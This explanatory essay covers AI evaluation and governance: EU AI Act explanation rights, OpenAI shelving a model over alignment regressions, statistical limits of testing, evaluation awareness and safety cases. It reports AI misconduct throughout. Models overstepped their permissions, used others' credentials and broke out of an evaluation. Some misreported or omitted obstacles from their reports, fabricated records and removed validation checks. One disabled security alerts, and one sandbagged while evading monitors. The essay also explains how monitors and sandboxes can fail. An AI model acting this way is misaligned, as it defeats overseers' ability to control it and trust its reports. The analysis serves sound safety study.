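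This is a right to an explanation of the decision, which is less than an explanation of the network. If a hospital sent a pneumonia patient home on the advice of an opaque model, it could tell her that the model rated her as low-risk based on her age, test results and medical history, and that a doctor examined her and agreed. That might satisfy Article 86 even if nobody knew why the model gave that rating. If the model was additive, the hospital could also show her how much each term added to her score, and she or her doctor might notice that asthma lowered it. The article doesn't specify whether the hospital has to provide that breakdown.

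The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, so it would probably cover a pneumonia model in an emergency department. Software that reads mammograms normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device covered by product-safety law, and the right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only for that reason. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore add little in practice to the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

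Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

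It is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also delayed. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86, which grants the right, is in the ninth. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. But Section 1 of the third chapter defines high-risk systems, so a hospital or a bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to.

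## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release decision based on test results

A mammography system does one job, so researchers can run a trial and count the cancers it misses. People use a general-purpose language model for thousands of jobs, including many its developers never thought of, and no single trial can cover them all. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

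OpenAI had built the model for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The model was meant to work as an agent, running programs and using online services as well as writing text, with less human help than earlier models needed.

### What the tests found

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model had failed to meet the company's standards for safety and alignment (how well a model does what people want it to do).

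Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. According to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not say which evaluations showed this, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

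A single task could show both faults. A user might ask an agent to repair a program, and the repair might need a database the agent isn't allowed to open. The agent could open it anyway with a password it found in another file, then report that everything went smoothly.

The model had also improved in one way. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. He was describing a general difficulty, not diagnosing the regression. An agent that gives up at every error message is of little use, but a very persistent one may try to get around security restrictions too. OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the regression and hoped to use the same base model for further training.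 The investigation concerns the opacity of training, because records of the failed tests show what the model did but not which part of its training made that more likely.

Many news reports mentioned the decision alongside a training pause that OpenAI had announced a week earlier, after another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision not to release the model as part of the normal course of business.

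OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, though this time OpenAI judged the model good enough to release. People have to decide how much of a fault like this is acceptable, even when tests can measure it.

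### A thousand trials without a failure

It takes less evidence to hold a model back than to release it. If a model misreports its work in 30 out of 1,000 trials, a developer can conclude that it has a problem without a theory of neural networks. But a model that completes all 1,000 trials without misreporting its work could still do so in the next one.

Statistics gives a limit on how often. If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. For 1,000 trials,

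(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would be a stroke of luck with odds of less than 1 in 20. A good shortcut for large n is 3/n. The bound sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of uses:

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day that the test can't rule out, at a million uses |
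|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may well be zero. Whether 3,000 failures a day would matter also depends on the kind of failure, since an incomplete progress report does less harm than a deleted database.

OpenAI got a clean result of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Even 50 trials without a failure would be enough to show that GPT-6 Astra did better on this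 test, because a model that fails 48% of the time has practically no chance of passing 50 times in a row. But they would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

Tests are therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for certifying one. The finding that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also came from comparing it with an earlier model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a larger test, a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's bound of 55 failures doesn't apply to this test because there were flags.

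Repeated testing makes a pass less convincing because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a release test by luck. If a developer retrains it after each failure without fixing the flaw, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping a fresh set of tests for the final version.

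### Situations nobody tested

The bound also holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose 2% of real tasks involve an expired password and a model oversteps its permissions in half of them, but none of the 1,000 trials include an expired password. The model passes every trial, yet its real failure rate is 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. Running a million more trials of the same kind would greatly lower the bound but prevent none of those failures. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, since they contained few asthma patients who had gone without intensive care.

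Some failures are hard to imagine in advance. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent turned off security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took this to include notifications from the monitoring system.

OpenAI therefore doesn't rely only on fixed tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. In these audits, according to Infobae, AI agents with large computing budgets search for ways to make a model fail. They found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records. Because an audit deliberately searches for faults, it is more likely than a random sample to find a rare one, but it can't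 show how common that fault is in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

Even trials with realistic tasks can be unrepresentative, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It tends to increase with each generation, since more capable models are better at noticing invented data or inconsistent answers from a tool.

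In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured the effect on six models. They compared cases from a test of whether models respect warnings to similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. Infobae reports that the share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested ranged across the models from 57.0% to 83.7% in the test and from 4.6% to 23.5% in the real cases.

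All six models did worse in the test when they thought they were being graded, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think this is because of what the models believed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of attempts where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. In those attempts, they presumably took the genuine warnings for part of the trick.

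So this test made the models look less safe than they were. But a model that correctly guesses the purpose of a different test could look safer than it is. Because the error can go in either direction, there is no standard correction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases with real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample. They also counted only what the models wrote down, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

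Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered its most aligned model. Apollo found the model's evaluation awareness high enough to undermine the results. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that evaluation awareness limits what the tests can show. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

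Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem because the tasks are real. But it detects failures only after people have begun to rely on the model, and much of it depends on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. Because the model was acting under instruction, this doesn't show that it does so on its own.

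### Does anyone need to understand the model?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI systems before they become much more powerful. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how systems so central and autonomous work. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models, which would reveal a tendency to deceive even if no test had triggered it. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems this way by 2027.

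His argument addresses the weakness that Apollo found in its own tests. If a model can change its behaviour when it notices a test, evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour is useful. But the methods for getting that evidence would have to be far more complete than circuit tracing was in 2025, and a model's internal workings may differ between a test and real use.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that developers grow an AI instead of designing it. They argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers but not the resulting numbers, so they can't choose what the system will want. They also call the field an alchemy, not yet a science. Rahimi and Recht had used the word to call for better experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, arguing that nobody is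 ready to build an AI smarter than people and that governments should stop the attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that testing improves ordinary products. They object that developers can test a superhuman AI only while it is too weak to escape or overpower them, when the behavior that matters is what it does once it is strong enough. Nineteenth-century engineers could examine the wreckage of a boiler and build a better one, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superhuman AI to do the same.

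Critics have replied that this relies on a sudden jump in ability. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a review that developers can observe a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to bring out its faults, and correct it as they go. If abilities grow gradually, each generation differs only somewhat from one that people have already tested and used. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that it gives little support for the assumption of a sudden jump.

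The case of GPT-6.1 Astra modestly supports the critics. OpenAI's tests detected a regression before release, and seven weeks later the company had a model it was willing to ship. Evaluation awareness is evidence for the other side, because it already makes behaviour in a test an unreliable guide to behaviour elsewhere, without any sudden leap. But it falls well short of supporting the book's conclusion. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models behaved better in real use than in the test, apparently because of a misunderstanding.

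OpenAI's leaders have moved partly towards making understanding a condition. In a proposal summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what they can understand. They suggest shared limits on capability, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first limit, the main criterion would be whether people can monitor what the models are doing. That is a weaker requirement than being able to explain a model's answers, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

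### Safety cases

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before continuing to train its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be required to continue any reinforcement learning run for these models.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries; OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, the developer has to argue why its test scores mean the system is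 safe, not just list them.

A simple safety argument for a training run might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company because it rarely tries to leave its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs), the sandbox usually stops it if it tries, and a monitor usually catches it if it gets out. If the model tries in 1% of runs, 1% of attempts succeed and the monitor misses 10% of those, harm could occur in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 of runs, or one in 100,000.

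Each of the three numbers could come from a test, but multiplying them is valid only if the second and third rates hold in runs where the model makes an attempt. A model skilled enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor missed every successful escape, the risk would be one in 10,000. Deciding which figure is closer to the truth requires an argument for why the safeguards would fail independently.

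The proposed guidelines include technical measures and rules for how the company makes decisions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Mowshowitz describe the main ones, which rely on tests and explanations to different degrees:

| Part of the guidelines | What tests can show | What needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data and graders | Whether known ways of cheating still earn rewards | Why removing those rewards should make the model less likely to cheat elsewhere |
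| Measuring alignment | How often the model misbehaves in chosen situations, and how often it recognises a test | Why the results should hold in other situations |
| Containment | Whether attackers, including other models, can break out | Why no other route out exists |
| Monitoring | What share of planted misbehaviour the monitor catches | Why the written reasoning would reveal a real attempt |
| Investigating incidents | Whether the fault comes back after a fix | What caused it |

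Developers can give the strongest explanations for containment, because people designed the computer networks and can say why a blocked connection stays blocked. Even these explanations can be wrong, as the gap that led to the September pause showed. For alignment, a developer can mostly offer tests. OpenAI gives a related reason for calling safety cases an aspiration, saying that new levels of capability bring complexity that makes it hard for these cases to be as rigorous as those in aviation. An aircraft engineer can use a theory of materials to calculate how a wing will behave under a load nobody has tried, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how an agent will behave in a situation it has never faced.

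The guidelines do address some of the weaknesses of testing. Under them, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, training might teach the model to leave out the plan and still cheat.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they wouldn't have governed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubted they would amount to a real safety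 case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Evidence from inside the model

The reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra all concerned its behaviour. Interpretability has so far had a supporting role in such decisions. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations connected with being in a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This gave some idea of how much evaluation awareness was improving the test results, though it didn't explain any particular answer.

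OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo will look for signs that training rewarded models for working against their developers. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they would have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

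Transluce, another of the four, will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment tests themselves. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the review will examine how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire's work could reveal a fault that those tests miss, but finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because current methods explain only part of what happens inside a model.
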